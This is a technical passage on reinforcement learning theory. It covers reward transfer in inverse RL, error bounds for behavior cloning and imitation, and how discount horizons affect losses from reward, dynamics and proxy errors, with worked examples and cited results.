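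Assumptions about the reward can provide information that demonstrations from one environment lack. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy, for example by assuming that doing nothing always earns zero. This selects one reward from each family of rewards that differ by shaping.

The transferred policy then depends heavily on the assumption. In the two-state example, the first expert acts at random and reveals nothing about the states. Assuming an average reward of 0 in both states gives a learned reward of 0 everywhere, while assuming averages of 0 and 1 gives the true reward.

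Hao and colleagues also compare two ways of using the data. The obvious method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in that estimate affect the new values in direct proportion. The other method solves the equations for both environments together, which removes this first-order effect. Its guarantee requires the expert's data to cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits in the new environment.

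### How large the constants are

The theorems for one and two experts contain constants that grow quickly with the effective horizon $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. For Shannon entropy, the factor multiplying $\hat\varepsilon$ in the two-expert bound grows as

$$H^2\,|A|^{H}\,e^{2R_{\max}H/\tau},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. For Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness based on the square roots of the action probabilities, it grows as $H^5$. With two actions and $R_{\max}=\tau$, doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 multiplies the Shannon factor by about $2\times10^{12}$ and the Tsallis factor by 32, if nothing else changes.

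The difference comes from how often the expert takes bad actions. With Shannon entropy of weight 1, an action worth 100 less than the best one has a probability of about $e^{-100}$, so no dataset will contain it. With Tsallis entropy, the probability is about one in 10,000. We can learn how bad an action is from demonstrations only if the expert sometimes takes it, and that information may matter a great deal under new dynamics.

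The bounds are also loose for short horizons. In the new environment of the two-state example, the quadratic upper bound with the published Shannon constant allows a regret of about 2,300 per step, but the actual regret is 0.48. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large and leave open the question of when they can be improved.

Their experiments therefore test the role of the angle rather than the size of the bound. They used a 6-by-6 grid in which wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased the second principal angle. They repeated the test with ten random true rewards and between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per expert.

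They then trained policies on the learned rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but rotated the effects of the four actions, so that "up" moved the agent right. In both, the policies did better when the experts' environments had a larger angle between them, and the effect was stronger with the rotated actions. When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the algorithm's starting values. The method also needed a great many demonstrations.

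### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If some pairs of environments reveal much more about the reward than others, a designer who chooses the environments well can need fewer demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this choice. The learner has a fixed set of environments and decides in each round where to ask the expert for demonstrations.

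For each environment, the algorithm calculates how much the optimal policy would change if part of the reward changed slightly. A large change means that demonstrations in that environment reveal a lot about that part of the reward. Shaping terms do not change the optimal policy. In the two-state example, the policy's sensitivity to the reward in state 1 in the second expert's environment is proportional to $\beta$ when $\beta$ is small. The information per demonstration is proportional to $\beta^2$, so halving $\beta$ quadruples the number of demonstrations required.

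The algorithm adds up the information from all demonstrations so far. Its bound on the regret in an environment is largest when the optimal policy there depends on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Demonstrations in the environment with the largest bound are also the most informative, so the algorithm requests those next. These calculations require a rough estimate of the reward, which the algorithm gets by visiting the environments in turn during a warm-up phase.

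After $n$ rounds, the worst regularized regret over the available environments is $O(1/n)$ up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. In the 2024 analysis by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, halving the bound takes about four times as many demonstrations.

The new rate depends on how many reward directions the environments can reveal. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. A learner that keeps visiting the environments in turn wastes demonstrations on redundant ones, so its guarantee can worsen in proportion to the number of environments.

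For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that doesn't shrink with $n$ and measures how much the optimal policy in that environment depends on reward directions that none of the available environments reveal. In the two-state example with $\beta=0$, no number of demonstrations from the two experts would reveal the sign of the reward in state 1, so the designer would have to add an environment in which actions matter.

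Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments and measured its worst regret over 1,000 new ones. In the "uniform" sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts. In the "arbitrary" sets, some pairs were nearly alike and others very different. The table shows regret multiplied by 100.

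| Method | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Expert's policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments actively made little difference when they were all about equally informative, and much more when they were not. The last two rows show that with demonstrations from only one environment, copying the policy worked better than learning a reward in both columns, even though the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers better.

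Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a set of 100 random mazes, where it needed 20 to reach the same regret that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. This version skipped the warm-up that the theorem requires, and the version with a warm-up caught up with it only after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues set the warm-up by hand to a third of the demonstrations because its theoretical length depends on unknown quantities.

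The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can move but can't reach any goal acts at random, which shows that the reachable cells all have the same reward.

So far, the method works only for environments small enough to list every state. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. If the expert is suboptimal under the assumed model, every guarantee includes an extra error term proportional to the shortfall.

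### When an arbitrarily small change is too much

In contrast to these guarantees, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, proves an impossibility result. They allow rewards to depend on the next state and assume that the expert's behavior depends only on the average reward for each state and action, as in the standard models. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones for even one state-action pair, some rewards that explain the expert's behavior are as far apart as possible in STARC distance under the new dynamics.

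One example is a grid whose edges wrap around. In the training environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, upper right or lower right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the opposite signs on the left. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so it is impossible to distinguish them by observing an expert there. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, optimizing the first reward makes it go right and optimizing the second makes it go left.

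This seems to contradict the theorem for a single expert, which allows transfer to similar dynamics. Part of the explanation is that the reward can depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, two environments can differ in every transition and still allow perfect transfer, as the two-state example with $\beta=0$ showed.

The size of the rewards also matters. If the agent slips only 1% of the time, the second reward must give 199 for each diagonal move to the right to keep the average at 1. The single-expert theorem excludes such extreme values because it assumes a limit on reward size through $D$, but the impossibility result assumes no limit.

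However, limiting the size of the reward doesn't restore a guarantee in terms of STARC distance. Skalse and Abate add the same large shaping term to the tiny rewards $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$. The two sums have the same size and produce nearly the same behavior from an expert whose policy varies smoothly with the reward, yet the STARC distance between them is the largest possible. The quadratic bounds still hold because they measure the loss in absolute terms, and the choice of policy changes the true return very little here.

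## How the bounds depend on the discount horizon

Changing the discount factor affects some guarantees much more than others. The effective horizon is $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, and the worst-case loss from a reward error $e$ is $2\|e\|_\infty h$, so the loss doubles when the horizon doubles. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return also doubles, so with a reward error of 0.001 the loss is at most 0.2% of the highest possible return at any horizon.

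Errors in the dynamics or in the policy's actions are worse, because one wrong transition or action can change every later reward. The table gives the largest possible loss as a share of $h$ when the error is 0.001. For the dynamics column, we double the coupled bound from the simulation lemma to get a regret bound. The action column uses the classical bound for imitating an expert, which we derive below.

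| Effective horizon | Reward error | Dynamics error | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |

The constant share in the reward column is reassuring only if the true reward also accumulates at every step. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the run, and the proxy gives the same reward plus 0.01 for every step spent waiting. Waiting forever has a proxy return of $0.01h$. With a horizon of 50, that is 0.5, so the optimizer goes to the goal. With a horizon of 200, it is 2, so the optimizer waits and gets no true reward. When the true reward comes only once, the tolerable error per step is proportional to $1/h$.

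Some constants grow faster than any power of the horizon, as the exponential factor for transferring a reward learned from Shannon-entropy experts showed.

### Imitating an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert rather than to maximize a reward. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each state from the demonstrations. As with a reward model, the error is small on the training data, but the trained policy's actions then determine which states it visits.

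Let the expert $\pi_E$ be deterministic, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action, averaged over the expert's occupancy measure. By the performance difference lemma, the clone's shortfall is $h$ times the average advantage of the expert's action over the clone's behavior, in the states the expert visits. This advantage is zero wherever the two agree. With rewards between 0 and 1, each disagreement costs at most $h$. Therefore

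$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \epsilon\,h^2.$$

In the A/B example, if $\pi_A$ is the expert and a clone chooses $b$ in one run out of ten, the clone's average error is only 0.001, because the expert spends 1% of its discounted time in the start state. The clone still loses 10% of the expert's return, or 4.95. The bound on this loss, scaled to a highest true reward of 0.5, is 5.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor of $h^2$ when error is measured by the KL divergence between action distributions. They use an example with absorbing states to show that this factor is unavoidable in the worst case. The factor falls to $h$ for a method that matches the expert's occupancy measure instead, as with their bounds for learned models.

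### Removing the extra factor

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behavior cloning's quadratic growth in lost reward with the horizon often comes from the analysis, though it long looked like an inherent weakness of the method. The paper considers runs of $T$ steps with a total reward between 0 and $R$, and a learner that picks a policy from a finite set $\Pi$ after seeing $n$ expert runs.

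The classical argument bounds the average error per step by roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$ and then multiplies by $RT$. If each step can earn a reward of 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows as $T^2$. Longer runs contain more data but don't necessarily reduce the error per step, because the steps within a run depend on each other and may all carry the same information. Each part of the argument is tight by itself.

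Foster and colleagues count runs instead of steps. Consider the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. The loss is at most $R$ times this probability. Until the first disagreement, the two policies behave identically and visit the same states, so the probability is the same along the clone's runs as along the expert's. Moving from the training data to deployment therefore adds nothing. The usual training loss for language models, the logarithmic loss, controls this probability directly, because minimizing it is the same as maximizing the likelihood of whole demonstrated runs. With probability at least $1-p$,

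$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/p)}{n}.$$

With 550 candidate policies and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 10. About 800 demonstrations are then enough to keep the loss below 10% of $R$, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. Under the classical argument, the number of demonstrations would have to grow in proportion to $T$.

The theorem assumes that the expert is deterministic and that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. When rewards are dense, the bound grows linearly in $T$ only if the policy also uses the same parameters at every step. If each step has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. In that case, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid quadratic growth.

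Experts who act partly at random are also harder to copy, with a worst-case loss of order $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. As a share of the maximum return, the loss still doesn't depend on $T$, but halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Keeping the absolute loss below a fixed amount takes a number of demonstrations proportional to $T^2$. The bound improves if the expert's random choices have little effect on its return.

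The learner can also ask the expert what to do in states that the clone reaches. DAgger, the best-known method of this kind, replaces $R$ in the bound for separate policies with the largest loss from a single wrong action, assuming that the expert acts afterwards. This can be a large improvement when the expert can recover from mistakes. But with shared parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no such method can improve on the logarithmic loss for every set of policies, even if a single mistake loses at most 1 unit of reward and the dynamics are known.

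The experiments varied the length of a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to remove the direct effect of length. The clone's loss did not grow with longer runs, and in the game it fell slightly. Simpler experiments with text generation gave largely the same result, though less clearly.

### Continuous actions

The argument for the logarithmic loss works only if the clone usually chooses exactly the same action as the expert. This is realistic for chess moves or words, but a clone's steering angle can be very close to the expert's without ever equaling it. The clone then disagrees at every step, so the probability of at least one disagreement is 1.

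In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control tasks in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. Their result covers imitators that are smooth and for which any added randomness does not depend on the state. For every such imitator, some task in the family makes the error in deployment over $T$ steps at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling that depends on the imitator's smoothness. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

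The construction uses two systems that an imitator can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system's expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other. Applying no control would keep both stable, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. An imitator that matches the demonstrations therefore destabilizes at least one system, where its small errors grow exponentially. Knowing the cost function doesn't help, because the missing information is about the dynamics.

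The theorem doesn't cover every policy. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction fails against policies that commit to several actions at once (action chunking) and against some policies whose randomness depends on the state, such as diffusion policies. Behavior cloning also works if the expert's data are spread widely enough around its usual path. In a simulation of a hard case, a diffusion policy did better than standard cloning, and adding action chunking improved it further. Applying no control produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy. If the dynamics are unstable, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that only observes the expert.

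### Coverage over a long run

A bound can depend on the horizon through terms in which $h$ doesn't appear. The bound for average reward error contains only one explicit factor of $h$, but its coverage ratios can grow exponentially with the length of a task.

In a lock with 20 steps and two buttons per step, one wrong press leads to a permanent dead end, and the right sequence opens a door to a room where the policy stays. Random presses open the door once in $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ runs on average. A policy that always presses the right buttons opens it every time, so its coverage ratio in the room is 1,048,576. Adding a step doubles the ratio.

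Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except in the room, where it is too high by 1 per step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the average error on the random data is less than one millionth. There is a 39% chance that a million random runs never open the door, so the designer may never see the error. A policy that opens the door spends 82% of its discounted time behind it, so its proxy return is too high by about 82.

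Learning the combination by trial and error takes many samples for the same reason. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) considers the number $W$ of steps that a planner must search exhaustively before its choices become optimal. With $A$ actions and runs of $T$ steps, some algorithm needs at most $T^2A^W$ samples, which is about 419 million for the lock. Many tasks are easier because good actions show results earlier. The paper's own measure is based on a shorter search that uses random play to evaluate the states where it stops. The paper also calls this measure the effective horizon, although it isn't $1/(1-\gamma)$. It was smaller than $W$ in 82% of the benchmark tasks. Random play doesn't help with the lock because it almost never opens the door from an early step.

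The ratio is huge because the data is random, not because of the lock itself. If the designer could choose the data freely, the right mixture of successful openings and wrong presses would cover every policy with a ratio of about 2.2. But collecting that mixture requires someone who knows the combination, and no one does if the designer is hoping training will discover it.

Small differences in behavior also add up over a long run. In the earlier example, the base policy enters a permanent bad state with probability 0.0001 per step, and a new policy enters it with probability 0.01 per step. Both policies keep the same action probabilities in every row below.

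| Effective horizon | Base policy's time in the bad state | New policy's time in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% |

If the proxy overrates the bad state by a fixed amount, it overestimates the new policy's return in proportion to the horizon times the share of time the policy spends in that state. At short horizons this share is roughly proportional to the horizon, so the overestimate grows almost quadratically. It grows linearly once the policy spends most of its time in the bad state. The basic bound, with its single factor of $h$, remains correct because it assumes the largest possible difference in occupancy at every horizon.

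### Planning with a shorter horizon

A designer who worries about long horizons could train the policy with a smaller discount factor than the one used to evaluate it. Let $\gamma$ and $h$ be the discount factor and horizon for evaluation, and let $\gamma'$ and $h'$ be the smaller discount factor and shorter horizon for planning. Ignoring later rewards loses some reward, but it also limits the loss that a faulty model can cause.

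Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study this trade-off when the reward is known and the designer estimates the dynamics from $n$ samples of each state-action pair. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-p$, the regret from any starting state is at most

$$(h-h')R_{\max}+2h'^2R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_{\gamma'}|}{p}}.$$

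The first term is the possible loss from planning with the shorter horizon, and the second is the loss from the inaccurate model. Here $|\Pi_{\gamma'}|$ is the number of deterministic policies that would be optimal under some dynamics, given the known reward and the discount $\gamma'$. With $\gamma'=0$ only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy if no actions tie. As $\gamma'$ approaches 1, nearly every policy is optimal under some dynamics.

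Jiang and colleagues prove that this set never loses a policy as the discount rises. Their proof slows the environment down by making each state sometimes repeat, so that a planner with a higher discount ranks policies there exactly as the original planner did in the original environment. Any policy that was optimal at the lower discount is therefore still optimal in the slowed environment at the higher one. A short planning horizon thus reduces overfitting, as a limit on model complexity does in ordinary statistics. Arumugam and colleagues found that the number of possible policies seems to grow gradually with the discount, which makes the discount a useful setting to adjust.

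The bound correctly implies that more data favors a longer planning horizon, but its values are very conservative. The following figures are for 10 states, 2 actions, $h=100$, $R_{\max}=1$ and 95% confidence, counting all 1,024 deterministic policies. With 10,000 samples per state-action pair, the bound is smallest at a planning horizon of about 10, where it limits the loss to 95 out of a possible 100. With a million samples per pair, it is smallest at a horizon of about 96, where it limits the loss to 52.

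Shorter horizons helped much more clearly in experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes of this size and estimated both rewards and dynamics from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each. They evaluated plans with a discount of 0.99, but the best discount for planning averaged less than 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Choosing the discount by cross-validation, which tests each plan on data not used to fit the model, came close to the best fixed choice at every sample size. Khetarpal and colleagues found that prior knowledge of the true dynamics also lengthens the best horizon.

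The same pattern appears in larger learned models. *HaM-World* (2026) keeps the model fixed and varies how many steps the planner looks ahead. The best lookahead was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6.

Better one-step accuracy doesn't guarantee better planning over longer horizons. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a model whose one-step errors differ by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better at short horizons, but at the longer horizon the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions because their plans overshot. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, so differences in accuracy may not explain these results.

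The term $(h-h')R_{\max}$ can also greatly overstate the loss, because ignoring the distant future loses little when actions hardly affect which state comes next. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies properties of the reward and the dynamics that limit this loss when the model is accurate. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) refines one of them by comparing only the actions in the short-horizon and long-horizon plans. The refined measure is zero once the planning discount is high enough for the two plans to agree.

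### The same trade-off with a faulty reward

For reward error, the bound gives no reason to shorten the horizon. Let the dynamics be correct, let the true reward lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reward error. The policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes the proxy return with discount $\gamma'$, and $\pi^*$ is optimal for the true reward with discount $\gamma$. Write $J_\gamma$ for the true return with discount $\gamma$. Since true rewards are never negative, lowering the discount can only lower a return, and by at most $(h-h')R_{\max}$. Therefore

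$$\begin{aligned}
J_\gamma(\pi^*)-J_\gamma(\hat\pi)\ &\le\ (h-h')R_{\max}+J_{\gamma'}(\pi^*)-J_{\gamma'}(\hat\pi)\\
&\le\ (h-h')R_{\max}+2\varepsilon h'.
\end{aligned}$$

The last step is the basic reward-error bound with horizon $h'$. Rearranging the result gives $hR_{\max}-h'(R_{\max}-2\varepsilon)$. Each step removed from the planning horizon adds $R_{\max}$ to the bound and subtracts $2\varepsilon$, so shortening the horizon improves the bound only if $2\varepsilon$ exceeds $R_{\max}$. In that case the bound is useless, because it is above $hR_{\max}$, the most that any policy can earn.

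By contrast, the loss from dynamics error grows faster than linearly in $h'$ at first. The table uses an evaluation horizon of 100, rewards between 0 and 1, and a worst-case error of 0.01. The dynamics column again uses twice the coupled bound.

| Planning horizon $h'$ | Bound with reward error | Bound with dynamics error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.2 | 91.7 |
| 25 | 75.5 | 84.7 |
| 42 | 58.8 | 82.4 |
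| 70 | 31.4 | 87.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99.5 |

With a dynamics error of $\delta$, the best planning horizon is about $0.41/\delta$. If that is longer than the evaluation horizon, as it would be here with an error of 0.001, shortening the planning horizon doesn't help.

The argument about counting policies also fails for rewards. Jiang and colleagues note that if the reward could vary along with the dynamics, every policy could be optimal at every discount. If a proxy gives a slightly higher reward for the wrong action in each state, even a planner that considers only the next reward will choose the wrong action.

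They also prove a second bound that covers estimated rewards. It replaces the number of policies with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidate value functions can fit random noise. In simulations they observed that this complexity rises with the discount, but they did not prove it. Their experiments estimated rewards by averaging noisy samples that were correct on average, so the errors shrank as data accumulated, whereas more data would not fix a proxy that measures the wrong thing.

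### What a shorter horizon can prevent

A worse bound does not always mean a worse policy. Suppose a robot can stay at one station and earn a true reward of 0.5 per step, or walk for five steps without reward to a second station and earn 0.4 per step there. The proxy reward is correct except at the second station, where it is 0.6 per step. The evaluation discount factor is 0.99.

With the full planning horizon of 100, the robot walks to the second station because its proxy return is 57 there and 50 if it stays. Its true return from walking is 38, so its regret is 12. With a planning horizon of 20, the five-step delay outweighs the extra proxy reward, and the robot stays. Its regret falls to zero, although the bound rises from 40 to 48. The robot also stays for any other planning horizon below about 28.

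The bound does not reflect this benefit because it allows the largest error to occur anywhere, including at the first station. A short horizon helps when the proxy is accurate in places the policy can reach quickly and too high in places further away, but it can also prevent a real improvement. If the second station's true reward were 0.6 and the proxy were correct, planning with the same horizon of 20 would lose 7 of true return.

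The only direct evidence here on how the horizon affects proxy optimization is weak. Karwowski and colleagues varied the discount factor in random decision processes and found milder Goodhart effects in myopic agents, which have a low discount factor. They measured the effect as the fall in true return from its peak during optimization, as a share of the achievable range. On their fitted line, the average fall rises from about 0.3% of that range at a discount factor near 0 to about 1.0% near 1. The correlation is only 0.07, so the discount factor explains about half a percent of the variation between runs.

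The experiment also can't show whether a shorter planning horizon protects the true return, because each run used the same discount factor for training and scoring. A low discount factor gives little weight to harm late in a run, so the measured falls in true return may be smaller even if the policies do just as much damage later. A better test would train policies on the same proxy with several discount factors and score them all with a single fixed one.

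### Rewards learned under another discount

Shortening the horizon carries an additional risk if the reward comes from demonstrations. As with a change in dynamics, a shaping term that was harmless during learning can become a real error. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping term for discount $\gamma_1$, so that $e=\gamma_1P\Phi-\Phi$. Under a new discount $\gamma_2$ we can write

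$$e=\big(\gamma_2P\Phi-\Phi\big)+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)P\Phi.$$

As before, only the term outside the brackets matters. It changes the proxy return of a policy $\pi$ by

$$\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}{1-\gamma_2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows a state-action pair drawn from the policy's occupancy measure under $\gamma_2$. Policies that spend their time in states with different potentials now gain or lose different amounts.

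In the A/B example, let $\Phi$ be 100 in B and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma_1=0.99$, the shaping term adds a reward of 99 for choosing $b$ and a penalty of 1 for every later step in B. The reward and the discounted penalties cancel, so an optimizer correctly goes to A. With $\gamma_2=0.98$, the planning horizon is 50 and the discounted penalties total only 49, so the proxy return is 50 for $\pi_B$ and 24.5 for $\pi_A$. The optimizer then goes to B and loses all the true reward. The same failure happens at any planning horizon below 67.

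The sign of the potential determines whether shortening or lengthening the horizon is dangerous. With the potential of −100 in B from the earlier examples, shortening the horizon is safe, but lengthening it beyond 199 makes the extra rewards in B large enough that the optimizer goes there. A designer who knows only that the reward explains the expert's behavior can't tell which case applies.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where the agent can reach its destination directly or through an intermediate state. The shaping adds $\gamma_1X$ for entering the intermediate state and subtracts $X$ for leaving it. When the agent discounts by $\gamma_2$, the detour gains $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X$. If the discounts differ at all, a large enough $X$ of the right sign reverses the agent's choice.

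Skalse and Abate prove a general version, similar to their impossibility result for new dynamics. Under the standard models of expert behavior, two rewards can fit the expert's behavior equally well with discount factor $\gamma_1$ but have the largest possible STARC distance with $\gamma_2$, unless the choice of action never affects the distribution over next states.

A limit on the potential restores a bound on the absolute loss. When the learned reward differs from the true one only by this shaping term, the regret under $\gamma_2$ is at most

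$$\frac{|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|}{1-\gamma_2}\,\big(\max\Phi-\min\Phi\big)+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

With a range of 100, the bound allows a loss of up to about 9 when the discount changes from 0.99 to 0.989. Because of the denominator, the same change allows a larger loss at longer horizons.

The problem can arise even if the designer never changes the planning discount. Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume a discount for the expert, and Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models aren't robust to even a slightly wrong one. They note that researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out which discount produced a given policy. For human demonstrators, there may be no correct value, because behavioral research suggests that people discount hyperbolically. An extra day's delay matters less to them the further away it is, and no single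 $\gamma$ reproduces that pattern.
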